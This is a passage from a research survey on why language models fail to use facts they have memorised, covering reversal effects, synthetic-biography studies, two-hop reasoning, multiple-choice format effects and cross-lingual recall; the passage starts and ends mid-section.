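| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |

The forward edit worked about 95% of the time in both models but didn't help them answer the reverse question. Adding a second entry for the reverse direction did help, and using many partly hidden versions of the statement for both entries raised the scores further, to 63.2% and 83.6%.

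Guo and colleagues traced the reason to where the lookup starts. In these models, the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into whichever name the question gives, and the next few layers use the result to find the fact. A forward question names the source and a reverse question names the target, so the two lookups start from different cues. Each cue barely activates an edit attached to the other.

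The editing method writes a narrow association at a chosen place, whereas training adjusts all the weights and may link the two directions in ways that an edit does not. The separation was also incomplete. On a second reverse test, which asked for a judgment instead of a name, the forward edit alone raised scores by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream. Still, the edits provide causal evidence in models of a practical size, and this evidence agrees with what Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred from distances and probes.

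A model can therefore pass a reversal test even if it doesn't store one fact that it can use in both directions. Suppose a model correctly names both Barrington's film and the film's director, and a developer then edits it to say that somebody else directed *A Journey Through Time*. The model may still name that film when asked what Barrington directed. A reader might mistake the contradiction for a reasoning failure, but the model would have looked up two separate entries, only one of which was out of date.

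Separate storage also limits what the remedies can prove about logic. They show that the model lacked an entry, because supplying one fixed the problem, but not that it can deduce a reverse fact from its weights, since it had been trained to predict the source from the target. Wang and Sun's models with one vector per entity and models trained with the identity bridge came closer to showing deduction, because neither kind had to predict the source of a test fact in a sentence that named the target. For an ordinary model trained on both directions, a correct reverse answer is evidence that it can recall that answer. Changing one direction and then testing the other would show whether it holds a single fact.

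## Synthetic biographies and facts that are memorised but cannot be used

A model that fails a reverse question can usually still answer the forward one. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could reproduce a person's biography word for word but could not answer even forward questions about that person.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each of them six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

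The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. Before the test, each model had therefore been trained on the biographies of everyone in it and on thousands of examples of how to answer such questions about other people.

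With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly. They predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, so they had encoded the facts. They also learned the answers for the first half of the people. On the second half, their average accuracy was only 9.7%, and even this overstates their ability. Accuracy reached 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model that always answered "New York" would get 13.7% of the employers' cities right. Together, these two attributes would account for nearly 8 of the 9.7 points.

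A model with 682 million weights did no better after 1,350 passes through the biographies. To test whether fine-tuning had overwritten the memorised facts, Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy rose only slightly.

What helped was knowledge augmentation before the fine-tuning:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the untaught half |
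|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The extra biographies contain no new facts. A single shuffle lowers accuracy, presumably because the birth date no longer comes straight after the name.

The models had memorized the biographies in both conditions, but their ability to recall the facts when asked rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) inaccurately summarizes this as a rise in memorization. Recall is also harder to achieve with real documents than with these biographies. The same paper cites a model with 70 billion weights that recalled only 62.7% of the facts in a set of Wikipedia-style documents, despite sophisticated augmentation.

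Mixing the questions into the original training also works. When the training data included one biography per person and, from the start, questions about half of the people, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly. It first learned the answers from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass the test. So one biography per person can be enough, as long as something in training leads the model to store the facts in a form it can use to answer questions.

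### Where the attribute is stored

To see what augmentation changes, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies into the trained models and stopped just before each attribute. At each point, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict all the attributes still to come. If the model has connected Anya with Meta, the classifier should predict her employer correctly soon after her name appears.

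In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% at the first point, before any attribute had appeared.

The first kind of model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton and studied Communications at MIT, worked for Meta". This let it continue the biography, where those details had already appeared, but a question about Anya's employer supplies only her name. A second set of classifiers saw only the name, and their results closely tracked the models' accuracy on questions.

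A low score from such a classifier doesn't prove that the link is missing, but fine-tuning also failed to extract the facts, even though it can change far more of the model than the classifiers did.

Varying some people's biographies can also help a model answer questions about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia instead of the celebrities did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach attributes to names, and then did so for everyone.

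This is unlike the reversal experiments, where training on some facts in both orders barely helped the model reverse facts it had seen in only one order. A model can evidently learn from examples a general way to store facts for forward recall, but it rarely learns one for reverse recall.

### Why BERT-style models do badly

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with a BERT-style model to test whether a fixed sentence order matters only because the model reads from left to right. They used masked language modelling at the usual 15% rate. The model answered questions about birth dates and majors well but struggled with the other attributes, even after augmentation.

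The cause is that the model can guess the hidden words from the visible ones, a familiar weakness of fixed-rate masking. If the training text hides "Bellevue" and leaves "WA" visible, the state is a better clue to the city than the person's name is, so training does little to link the city to the person. Birth dates avoid this problem because the month, day and year were chosen independently and can't be used to predict one another, and many majors avoid it because they are single words.

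### The year without the date

A model that can answer a question about a person may still be unable to give part of the answer on its own. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could give Anya's birth date as October 2, 1996, and still fail when asked for the year alone. The year always followed the month and day in the training text, so the models had learned to produce "1996" after "October 2" and couldn't give the year without first giving the month and day.

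The order of two attributes can matter in the same way. Some of the training sets always gave the employer before the employer's city. A model trained on five such biographies per person, with the full name in every sentence, was nearly perfect when asked for Anya's employer and then the city, but did much worse when asked for the city first. Each employer has one headquarters, so the model could learn that Meta is in Menlo Park without connecting Menlo Park with Anya, and it then had to write the company before it could give the city. When the researchers shuffled the sentences in the biographies, the model could answer in either order.

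A model can link two attributes that have no real connection. In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's birth date and birth city independently at random and shuffled the sentences, but always put the date before the city. The classifiers were much better at predicting the city once the date had appeared, because the model had attached the city partly to the date.

These failures make sense if recalling a fact depends on the text that came before it in training. When the model answers a question, the preceding text includes whatever it has already written of the answer. If the model were instead consulting a record of Anya's life, it should be able to give the last part of any date it can give in full.

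### From the attributes to the name

Every biography started with the person's name, so asking for the name tests the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li call this inverse search and tried ten kinds of question. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was close to zero, and it stayed there when they mixed the questions into the original training, used five shuffled biographies per person with the full name in every sentence, or moved to 50 times as much data and larger models.

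Some of these questions are unfair because a birth date alone often fits several people. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 100,000 people. But all six attributes together almost always identify one person, and the models still failed when given all six.

Accuracy improved only when the researchers moved the name to a later sentence, so that at least one attribute came first, and then the question no longer required a reversal, strictly speaking. Zhu and colleagues' theory of weight asymmetry predicts this result. GPT-4's trouble recalling the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice* looks like the same effect in a much larger model.

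Knowledge augmentation did not help here because none of the reworded and shuffled biographies required the model to produce the name "Anya" from attributes that came before it.

### Even or odd?

The recall explanation is hardest to defend when the model can recall the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, after which the models could give almost everyone's birth date when asked. They then fine-tuned these models to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. For Anya, who was born in October, the tenth month, the answer is yes.

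There are only 12 months, so a few dozen examples should be enough to learn the task. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model answered correctly for 75.9% of new people, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also trained a version that wrote out the month first in half of its examples ("October. Yes."). When this version wrote the month before answering, it scored 94.2%.

They also recorded how often it wrote the correct month, which was 91.0%. Suppose that the model always judges parity correctly once the month is on the page. If it writes the right month, its answer is right. If it writes a wrong month, its answer should be right about half the time by luck. Its expected accuracy is then

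$$91.0\% + 9.0\% \times 50\% = 95.5\%.$$

The actual figure was 94.2%. The calculation, which uses only the model's recall and assumes perfect logic, is 1.3 points too high. If wrong months lead to a correct answer half the time, the gap means the model misjudged the parity of a correctly written month about 1.4% of the time, and more than three-quarters of its mistakes came from recalling the wrong month.

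The same calculation works for other amounts of fine-tuning:

| People in fine-tuning | Trained and tested without the month | With the month written | Month correct | Predicted with the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 82.3% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| 25,000 | 86.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

It also works for subtracting one person's birth month from another's, which requires recalling two facts. The model wrote a month correctly 78.1% of the time, so it should get both right about 61% of the time. Allowing for lucky guesses raises the prediction to 64.2%, and the model scored 61.5%.

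The calculation accounts for the errors the model makes when it writes the month, but not for why it does so much worse when it answers immediately. The model can recall the birth date and applies the rule almost perfectly to a written month, so the gap doesn't come from lacking either one. Practice at writing the month didn't close the gap. At 10,000 people, the version trained on both kinds of example scored 80.3% when it had to answer immediately.

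The failure is more severe for comparisons than for parity. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked the model which of two people had the luckier major. With 50,000 people in the fine-tuning set, the model scored 53.9% when it answered immediately, barely above chance, and 99.6% when it wrote the two majors first. In a larger version of the experiment, the model's accuracy when answering immediately was still barely above chance after 2.5 million examples.

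Writing the major helps because it puts that fact in the model's context. The extra steps of computation before the answer don't explain the improvement, since padding the answer with meaningless words made no noticeable difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the weakness is inherent to language models. That claim seems stronger than their evidence supports, because their models were first trained on these operations in a fairly short round of fine-tuning. In a later part of their series, they argue that such skills have to develop during pre-training, and that teaching them afterwards would take something closer to more pre-training. A model trained from the start to perform these operations on many stored facts might do much better.

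### Joining two stored facts

In the parity task, the model applies a rule to one recalled fact. A two-hop question requires it to recall one fact and use the result to look up another. For example, to answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?", the model must recall that Russ is married to Hay, and then that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which appears in both facts but not in the question.

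*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first published as *The Two-Hop Curse*, describes a controlled test with 693 invented trios of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of every question. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question, to teach the models the task. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts.

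On those 243, the models answered well when they wrote out their steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they recalled each fact on its own. For the two models where the researchers could check, the right city was also no more probable than a random one, so there was no sign of even a weak link between the facts.

One possible cause is the order in which a transformer looks up facts. A question passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. If Hay's birthplace is stored in a lower layer than the fact that Hay is Russ's spouse, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were scattered at random over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have got about half the questions right. The researchers also forced the facts about spouses into lower layers and the facts about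 birthplaces into higher ones, but this didn't help.

A model can sometimes combine facts internally. In a second experiment, Llama learned only an invented person's favourite programming language, such as Scala, and then had to name the language's creator, whom it already knew from pre-training. It got about 20% of these questions right without writing anything first. Shortcuts can't explain this, because no text had connected the invented person with the language's creator.

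### A fact in the wrong place

Two papers from 2026 attribute the problem to how fine-tuning stores new facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026), six models learned biomedical and academic facts that were new to them. The models memorized at least 97% of the facts but correctly chained two together only 5% to 18% of the time.

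The researchers then copied the model's internal state for the entity named in the question from one layer to another while the model was answering. This adds no information, since the state comes from the same model reading the same question. Accuracy on chained facts rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Qwen2.5-7B went from 12.4% to 50.4% on the biomedical questions. The model therefore had the information it needed for some of the questions it had missed, but in a layer where the second lookup couldn't use it. These accuracy gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best.

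Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, makes the stronger claim that the reasoning is intact and only the storage is wrong. A model fine-tuned on the fact that someone has become a citizen of Japan can state that fact nearly every time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's head of state or just answers "Japan". Fine-tuned models got about 30% of such questions right.

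Shi recorded the original model's internal state as it processed the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence, then inserted that state into the fine-tuned model as it processed "the country of citizenship of" the person. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain depended on which entity was inserted.

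Shi then used the diagnosis to design a training method, which adds a term to the loss that makes the model's state for "the country of citizenship of" the person resemble its state for "Japan". Without training on any two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of them correctly, compared with 54% on the same questions with its original facts. On the test with invented people and real entities, the method raised Llama's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity directly.

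This is the best evidence that two-hop failures come from how facts are stored, because only the form of the stored fact changed. Training on practice questions instead did no better than plain fine-tuning. But the argument holds only if the model learned the second fact in pre-training and can look it up from an internal state. When both facts are new, as with Russ and Hay, the second may be unusable too.

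### A second copy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied that harder situation by training eight-layer models from scratch on invented facts and some two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question. If they had seen that fact only on its own, they failed however long the training went on.

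In these models, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity correctly. For a one-step question, they also retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only had to turn it into an output. A two-hop question required the upper layers to do the second lookup, which they had never learned to do from the single facts. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially when the researchers trained the upper layers on the same single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. It also rose when they ran the same four layers twice, so that both steps used the same weights.

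Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers learn to map answers to outputs rather than to reason. But the result can also be described as a storage gap. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that a standard transformer can't reuse its first lookup for the second step, so it needs another copy of each fact in its later layers. This resembles the reversal curse, where the model needs a separate entry for each direction of a fact.

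However, shared layers do not fully solve the problem. Zhang and Chen built models that run their layers twice and feed the bridge entity into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. When trained with a loss on the answers alone, two of the three designs answered almost every new two-hop question. With ordinary next-token training, the most successful design peaked at 78% on average, and then its accuracy declined in most training runs. During the decline, it could still recall both facts separately, but it made errors in the second step.

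A model that correctly answers a separate question about each of two facts may still be unable to use both in a two-hop question. The second lookup may need a form of the fact that the single question doesn't test, so failing the two-hop question doesn't prove that the model's logic is at fault.

### Storage, retrieval or inference inside the network

The failure to use memorized biographies is mostly a storage problem. The facts are in the weights but tied to the wrong cue, and fine-tuning on questions can't change that. The missing birth year is better described as a retrieval problem, because the same model produces the year once it has written the month and day. The evidence suggests that inverse search fails because training never created the link it needs.

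Parity errors are harder to classify. If a fact counts as available whenever the model can recall it on request, then a model that knows Anya's birth date but misjudges whether the month is even or odd has failed at inference. The error is instead a failure of availability if a fact must also be in a form that the next step can use. This second description fits the evidence better, because the model applies the rule almost perfectly once the month is written out. But it gives up part of the original claim, since the model now fails at recalling a fact and using it in a single pass, rather than at recall alone.

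Some two-hop failures occur even when the prompt contains all the facts. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series tested models of up to 8 billion weights with a prompt that stated three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of those others immediately. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Most models scored close to that, and the best reached only about 50%, a lead that mostly disappeared with 500 tokens of unrelated text in between. In a similar test that stated the year directly, all the models scored at least 99% when there was no extra text.

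The prompt contained all the necessary information, so this is an inference failure by any definition. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises. A small transformer they trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then quite suddenly reached 100% accuracy, so the limitation isn't inherent in the design.

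Given these results, the control from the celebrity experiments has to be run differently for two-hop questions. The model should have to answer immediately in both conditions, because putting both facts in the prompt and also letting it write out its steps would change two things at once. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Llama 3 8B scored at chance when it had learned the two facts separately, but it had some success answering immediately when both were in its prompt among ten unrelated trios. A good part of that model's difficulty is therefore in retrieving the stored facts. Better storage would not have been enough for the models that guessed about the birth years.

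## Facts that fail in another format or language

A model can answer a factual question correctly but get it wrong when the same question is multiple choice or in another language. Neither change makes the question logically harder, and including the right answer among the choices should make it easier.

### Open questions and multiple choice

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' sentences about invented celebrities. (This is a different Lin from the one who introduced the identity bridge.) They left out the facts that appear in both orders and tested the rest in two formats. In the open format, the model had to produce the answer itself. In the multiple-choice format, it picked from four options, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. Llama-2 13B scored as follows:

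| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 95.6% | 66.8% |
| Name, then description | Description | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description, then name | Name | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Description, then name | Description | 91.0% | 27.8% |

The open scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the reply, so the lowest scores may come from only a few shared words.

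The second row shows the reversal curse on open questions, but the model does well once it can see the options. In the fourth row, the model could nearly always name a person from the description, yet it did little better than guessing when that person's name was among the options. All six models behaved this way, as did two with 70 billion weights. Llama-3 70B fell from 95.8% on the open questions to 26.7% with options. The same models coped with the options format when the name had come first in training, so the format itself wasn't the obstacle.

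### Starting from names

Lin and colleagues propose that models start recalling from names. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks who directed *A Journey Through Time*, and Daphne Barrington is one of the options. The model can recall what it learned about each person listed, and Barrington's name leads to the film. This is forward recall, which the open-ended version of the question doesn't allow because her name isn't there to start from.

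The proposal fits Zhu and colleagues' weight asymmetry, because listing Barrington's name as an option makes it an input instead of a possible output. In Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test, the names were only outputs, which may be why the results showed no sign of the fact.

When trained on description-first facts, the model learned to get from the symphony *Abyssal Melodies* to Uriah Hawthorne but not from Hawthorne to the symphony. It could still answer correctly by ignoring the options and recalling the name from the description, but it apparently starts from the names. A looser association between names and descriptions can't explain the results, because the two appear together equally often in both sets of facts.

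To see how the models chose their answers, Lin and colleagues told four of them to write down the most relevant fact first. When the question gave a description and listed names, Llama-2 13B made a name the subject of its sentence 94.6% of the time for name-first facts and 89.0% of the time for description-first ones. The lowest figure for any model was 70.5%. Models without the fine-tuning also made the name the subject when the questions were about real celebrities such as J.K. Rowling.

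These counts are weaker evidence than they look, since English sentences about people usually start with the person. Lin and colleagues found that the name was the subject in 76.9% of a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention someone by name. They suspect that the models' bias comes from such text. That's plausible, but a model could also have learned to write sentences this way without recalling facts in that order.

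They therefore looked at the models' attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. For layer $l$, they calculated a saliency score

$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|,$$

where $A_{h,l}$ holds the attention weights of one part of the layer, called a head, and $L$ is the loss. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. A link between two tokens scores highly if its weight is large and a small change in it would affect the loss. In the middle and later layers, the links from names to the answer scored higher than those from descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options. But the scores are averages per token, so a long description might look unimportant only because its influence is spread over more tokens.

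One of their attempted remedies provides better evidence. They trained Llama-2 13B to fill in blanks, a method that had already helped with reversals. Its score on open reverse questions about name-first facts rose from 2.2% to 87.9%. But on description-first facts, it scored only 25.7% when asked to describe a named person, and its multiple-choice scores stayed at 29.7% and 33.2%. We'd expect the low multiple-choice scores if the model starts from names, because it still couldn't get from most of these names to their descriptions.

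Longer training didn't help either. Multiple-choice accuracy on description-first facts stayed near chance through 20 passes over the data. Practice on multiple-choice questions about other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names helped only with those celebrities. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, practice questions about some people did help with others, but every biography started with the name.

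Lin and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with invented novels and their plots instead of people. The models could use what they had learned to answer multiple-choice questions only if the title had come before the plot in training.

### The Pendleton trace

In one printed example, the training text named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, always with the description before the name. The researchers then asked Llama-2 13B to write down a relevant fact before matching the description with Hawthorne, Xavier Pendleton, Aurora Chamberlain or Katrina Shelton. The model wrote that Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and chose Pendleton on that basis.

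A reader of this trace would probably conclude that the model has stored Pendleton as the symphony's composer. Because the answer follows from the stated fact, the reader would trace the error to that fact and suppose that the model had never learned who the composer was, or had mixed up two people. The obvious remedy would be to train the model more on the sentence about Hawthorne.

This diagnosis is wrong, because the fine-tuned model answered "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies* without being given options. It had learned the fact, and repeating the same sentence would be unlikely to help, given the result after 20 passes. But it could not recall the fact from Hawthorne's name. When asked to say something about him, it described a meteorologist who had predicted the Great Storm of 2059. Seeing his name among the options therefore gave the model no basis for choosing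 him over Pendleton.

In the trace, the model wrote Pendleton's name before anything about the symphony, and it could take most of the rest of the sentence from the question. So the model had in effect chosen its answer by the time it wrote the name, even though the sentence looks like a premise for that answer.

This may also explain why writing down a fact before answering lowered Llama-2 13B's accuracy on name-first facts from 70.3% to 48.9% when the options were names, but raised it from 66.8% to 96.0% when the options were descriptions. With descriptions as options, the question contains only one name, so the model can start with it and recall the right description, whereas with names as options, it has to choose one of four names before recalling anything in writing.

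The Pendleton answer comes from a poor search of the model's memory rather than a wrong conclusion from available premises. One could still call it bad reasoning, since the model had a way to reach the answer and didn't use it, while a sensible person taking the test would cover the options and answer from memory first. A simple test would be to ask the open question first and show the options afterwards. Hawthorne's name would then be in the context, and the model should choose him.

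### Facts learned in one language

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. This fact is common on German websites and rare elsewhere, so a model may be able to name Meister when asked in German but not when asked in Hindi.

*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recall facts in a language other than the one they were published in. Gemini wrote questions about Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and people checked the questions and their translations. The final test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages, which the models answered from memory. The transfer score is the share of questions a model answered correctly in another language, out of those it got right in the article's own language. GPT-4o had the highest score, at 67.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0%.

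Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, gave the same test to 20 models, including these:

| Model | Accuracy in other languages | Points below article's language | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 8.0 | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 52.3% | 13.4 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 10.3 | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 2.4 | 61.0% |

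The transfer score can overstate the gap. A model with an even chance of answering any question correctly in any language would have no language gap, but its transfer score would be only 50%, because it would miss, by chance, half of the questions in Hindi that it got right in German. Bajpai and colleagues avoid this by asking each question ten times and comparing how often the model succeeds in each language. On their measure, where 100 means equal success, Gemini 3 Flash scores 84.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 73.5, so a gap remains, but it is smaller than the transfer scores indicate.

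### Missing facts and weak language skills

A model might fail in Hindi simply because its Hindi is poor. To check this, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help:

| Help in the prompt | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| Name of the article's language | 70.0% |
| Title of the article | 75.8% |
| Passage from the article, untranslated | 96.0% |

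In the last condition, the model might read a passage in German and answer a question about it in Hindi. It nearly always succeeded, so it knew both languages well enough for the task. This control is like putting the sentence about Barrington in the prompt. The effect of the title hint is weaker evidence, because a title such as "Tobias Meister" sometimes gives the answer away. The name of the language doesn't give the answer away, but it still raised the score by nearly eight points.

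Maths problems are another way to check how well a model reads a language, since a model that reads Hebrew or Hindi badly should also struggle with sums in those languages. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of school maths problems in ten languages other than English, only 0.4 points below its English score. On their measure, averaged over all the models, factual recall scored 79.1 for languages that share a script and 61.7 for languages that don't, while maths scored 89.6 and 89.1. A different script evidently makes it harder to recall a fact but not to reason about a problem in the prompt.

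It is less clear that language gaps in small models are recall failures. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and asked about a recent fact that only the second article contained. Five larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well when asked in either language. Three models with 8 billion weights did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The fact was in the prompt, so this gap was not a failure to recall it from the weights. Researchers therefore need to test a small model with the fact in the prompt before they attribute its language gap to recall.

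Ki and colleagues also altered the English article to contradict the other one. The models then tended to follow the article written in the language of the question. So a model with access to documents can give different answers in two languages even when nothing is missing from its stored knowledge.

### Reaching the fact through another language

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to suit it, and reason in that language before answering. Accuracy on *ECLEKTIC* questions was 15 points higher than when the models answered directly. Reasoning in the language of the question added 6 points, and reasoning in English added 9. The prompts contained no new facts, so many of the answers the models missed when answering directly must already have been in their weights.

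In both this method and GPT-4's use of verse numbers to find the preceding verse of the Bible, the model writes something that makes the stored fact easier to recall. Diskind and colleagues give the example of a question that a model answers correctly only when it reasons in Japanese rather than English. Someone who read only the English trace would think the model didn't know the answer.

This could easily happen in practice, because models don't necessarily reason in the language of the question. Bajpai and colleagues found that the Gemini models did about 95% of their thinking on these questions in English, whatever the question's language. Thinking still helped overall, but a model thinking in English may fail to recall a particular fact that it could recall in another language.

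### Controlled training

All the tests based on Wikipedia assume that a fact with no article in a language is also rare in that language's training text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled the text instead. They took a small English model and trained it further on Persian, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the people and places in their test. The model then had to choose the right ending for Persian sentences from five candidates:

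| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All mentions deleted | 32.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Similar amount deleted at random | 47.2% |

Complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. With the mentions deleted, the gain was 6.4 points, so less than a third of the full gain could have come from facts learned in English. The random deletions did no harm, so the drop was due to the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text. Transfer was better for subjects that the English text mentioned often, and close to zero for those it mentioned fewer than 1,000 times.

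Oji and colleagues deliberately chose plausible wrong candidates. When they replaced these with random ones, the same model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.4%, probably because it could match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing anything about the person. Easy options can therefore make it look as if a model has transferred facts between languages.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, went further and trained bilingual models from scratch. They added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each language. For accuracy in language $A$, they fitted the equation

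$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the number of times the fact appeared in each language. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ is then the value of reading a fact in the other language, compared with reading it in the language of the question. Weak Arabic would make the model learn less from Arabic text as well, so dividing by $\beta_A$ largely separates transfer from general ability in a language.

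For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% over the two directions, so reading a fact a hundred times in one language had about the same effect as reading it once in the other. The ratio was only slightly higher for English and Russian, at 1.9%, and reached 5.9% in a larger model with 7 billion weights.

Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. The grammar, the spelling and the way words split into tokens were identical, but the ratio was −2.6%, effectively zero. When they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of its vector, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

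Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep facts from transferring, but they aren't the only obstacle between real languages. Translating the Arabic text word by word into English tokens raised the ratio to 12.6% at best. Large commercial models score much higher than this on *ECLEKTIC*, perhaps because they train on far more text and because some of the facts also appear in other languages.

### Language and direction compared

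The similarity to the reversal curse is easiest to see with the two copies of English. Training on a sentence in the first copy changes how the model responds to that copy's tokens, but nothing directs those changes to the second copy's tokens. Similarly, nothing directs an update about Alice's husband to questions about Bob's wife. Names in different scripts may also create the binding problem that Wang and Sun described.

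Language gaps can also depend on the direction of transfer. When Goldman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts from Hindi articles had an average transfer score of 78.6% in other languages, but facts from other languages scored only 59.6% in Hindi.

Faulty logic is an even less likely explanation here than it is for reversals. Translating a question about who dubs Brad Pitt keeps the direction of the relation and the answer the same, so the model only has to connect two ways of referring to the same thing.

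The larger difference is that language gaps are usually partial. After fine-tuning on name-first facts, GPT-3 gave the right celebrity no higher a probability than a random one. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that answers in a second language tend to scatter around the right one. When asked in another language when Kreeda Bharati was founded, a question drawn from a Hindi article, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers that averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. The correct answer is 1992. For about 90% of the questions from *ECLEKTIC*, they found that ten answers in a second language were, on average, about as close to those in the original language as correct answers in different words would be.

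That 90% is probably too high, because a model that knew only that Kreeda Bharati was a modern organization might also guess dates around 1990. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by at most 12 points, which suggests that scatter is only part of the problem. Still, combining answers is a practical way to tell the two kinds of gap apart. Asking a question ten times in Hebrew and taking the most common answer will sometimes recover a fact that the model learned in Hindi, but asking the fine-tuned GPT-3 ten times who directed *A Journey Through Time* would mostly produce the names of other celebrities.

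## Wikipedia facts that models store but do not recall

Outsiders can't search a commercial model's weights or training text for a fact it gets wrong. Calderon and colleagues worked around this by using facts from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on. They asked about each fact in several ways to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.

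### Ten questions for each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Wikipedia's article names Love and Money before Paterson, so the band is the source and Paterson is the target. Each fact has ten questions:

| What they test | Questions | Example |
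|---|---|---|
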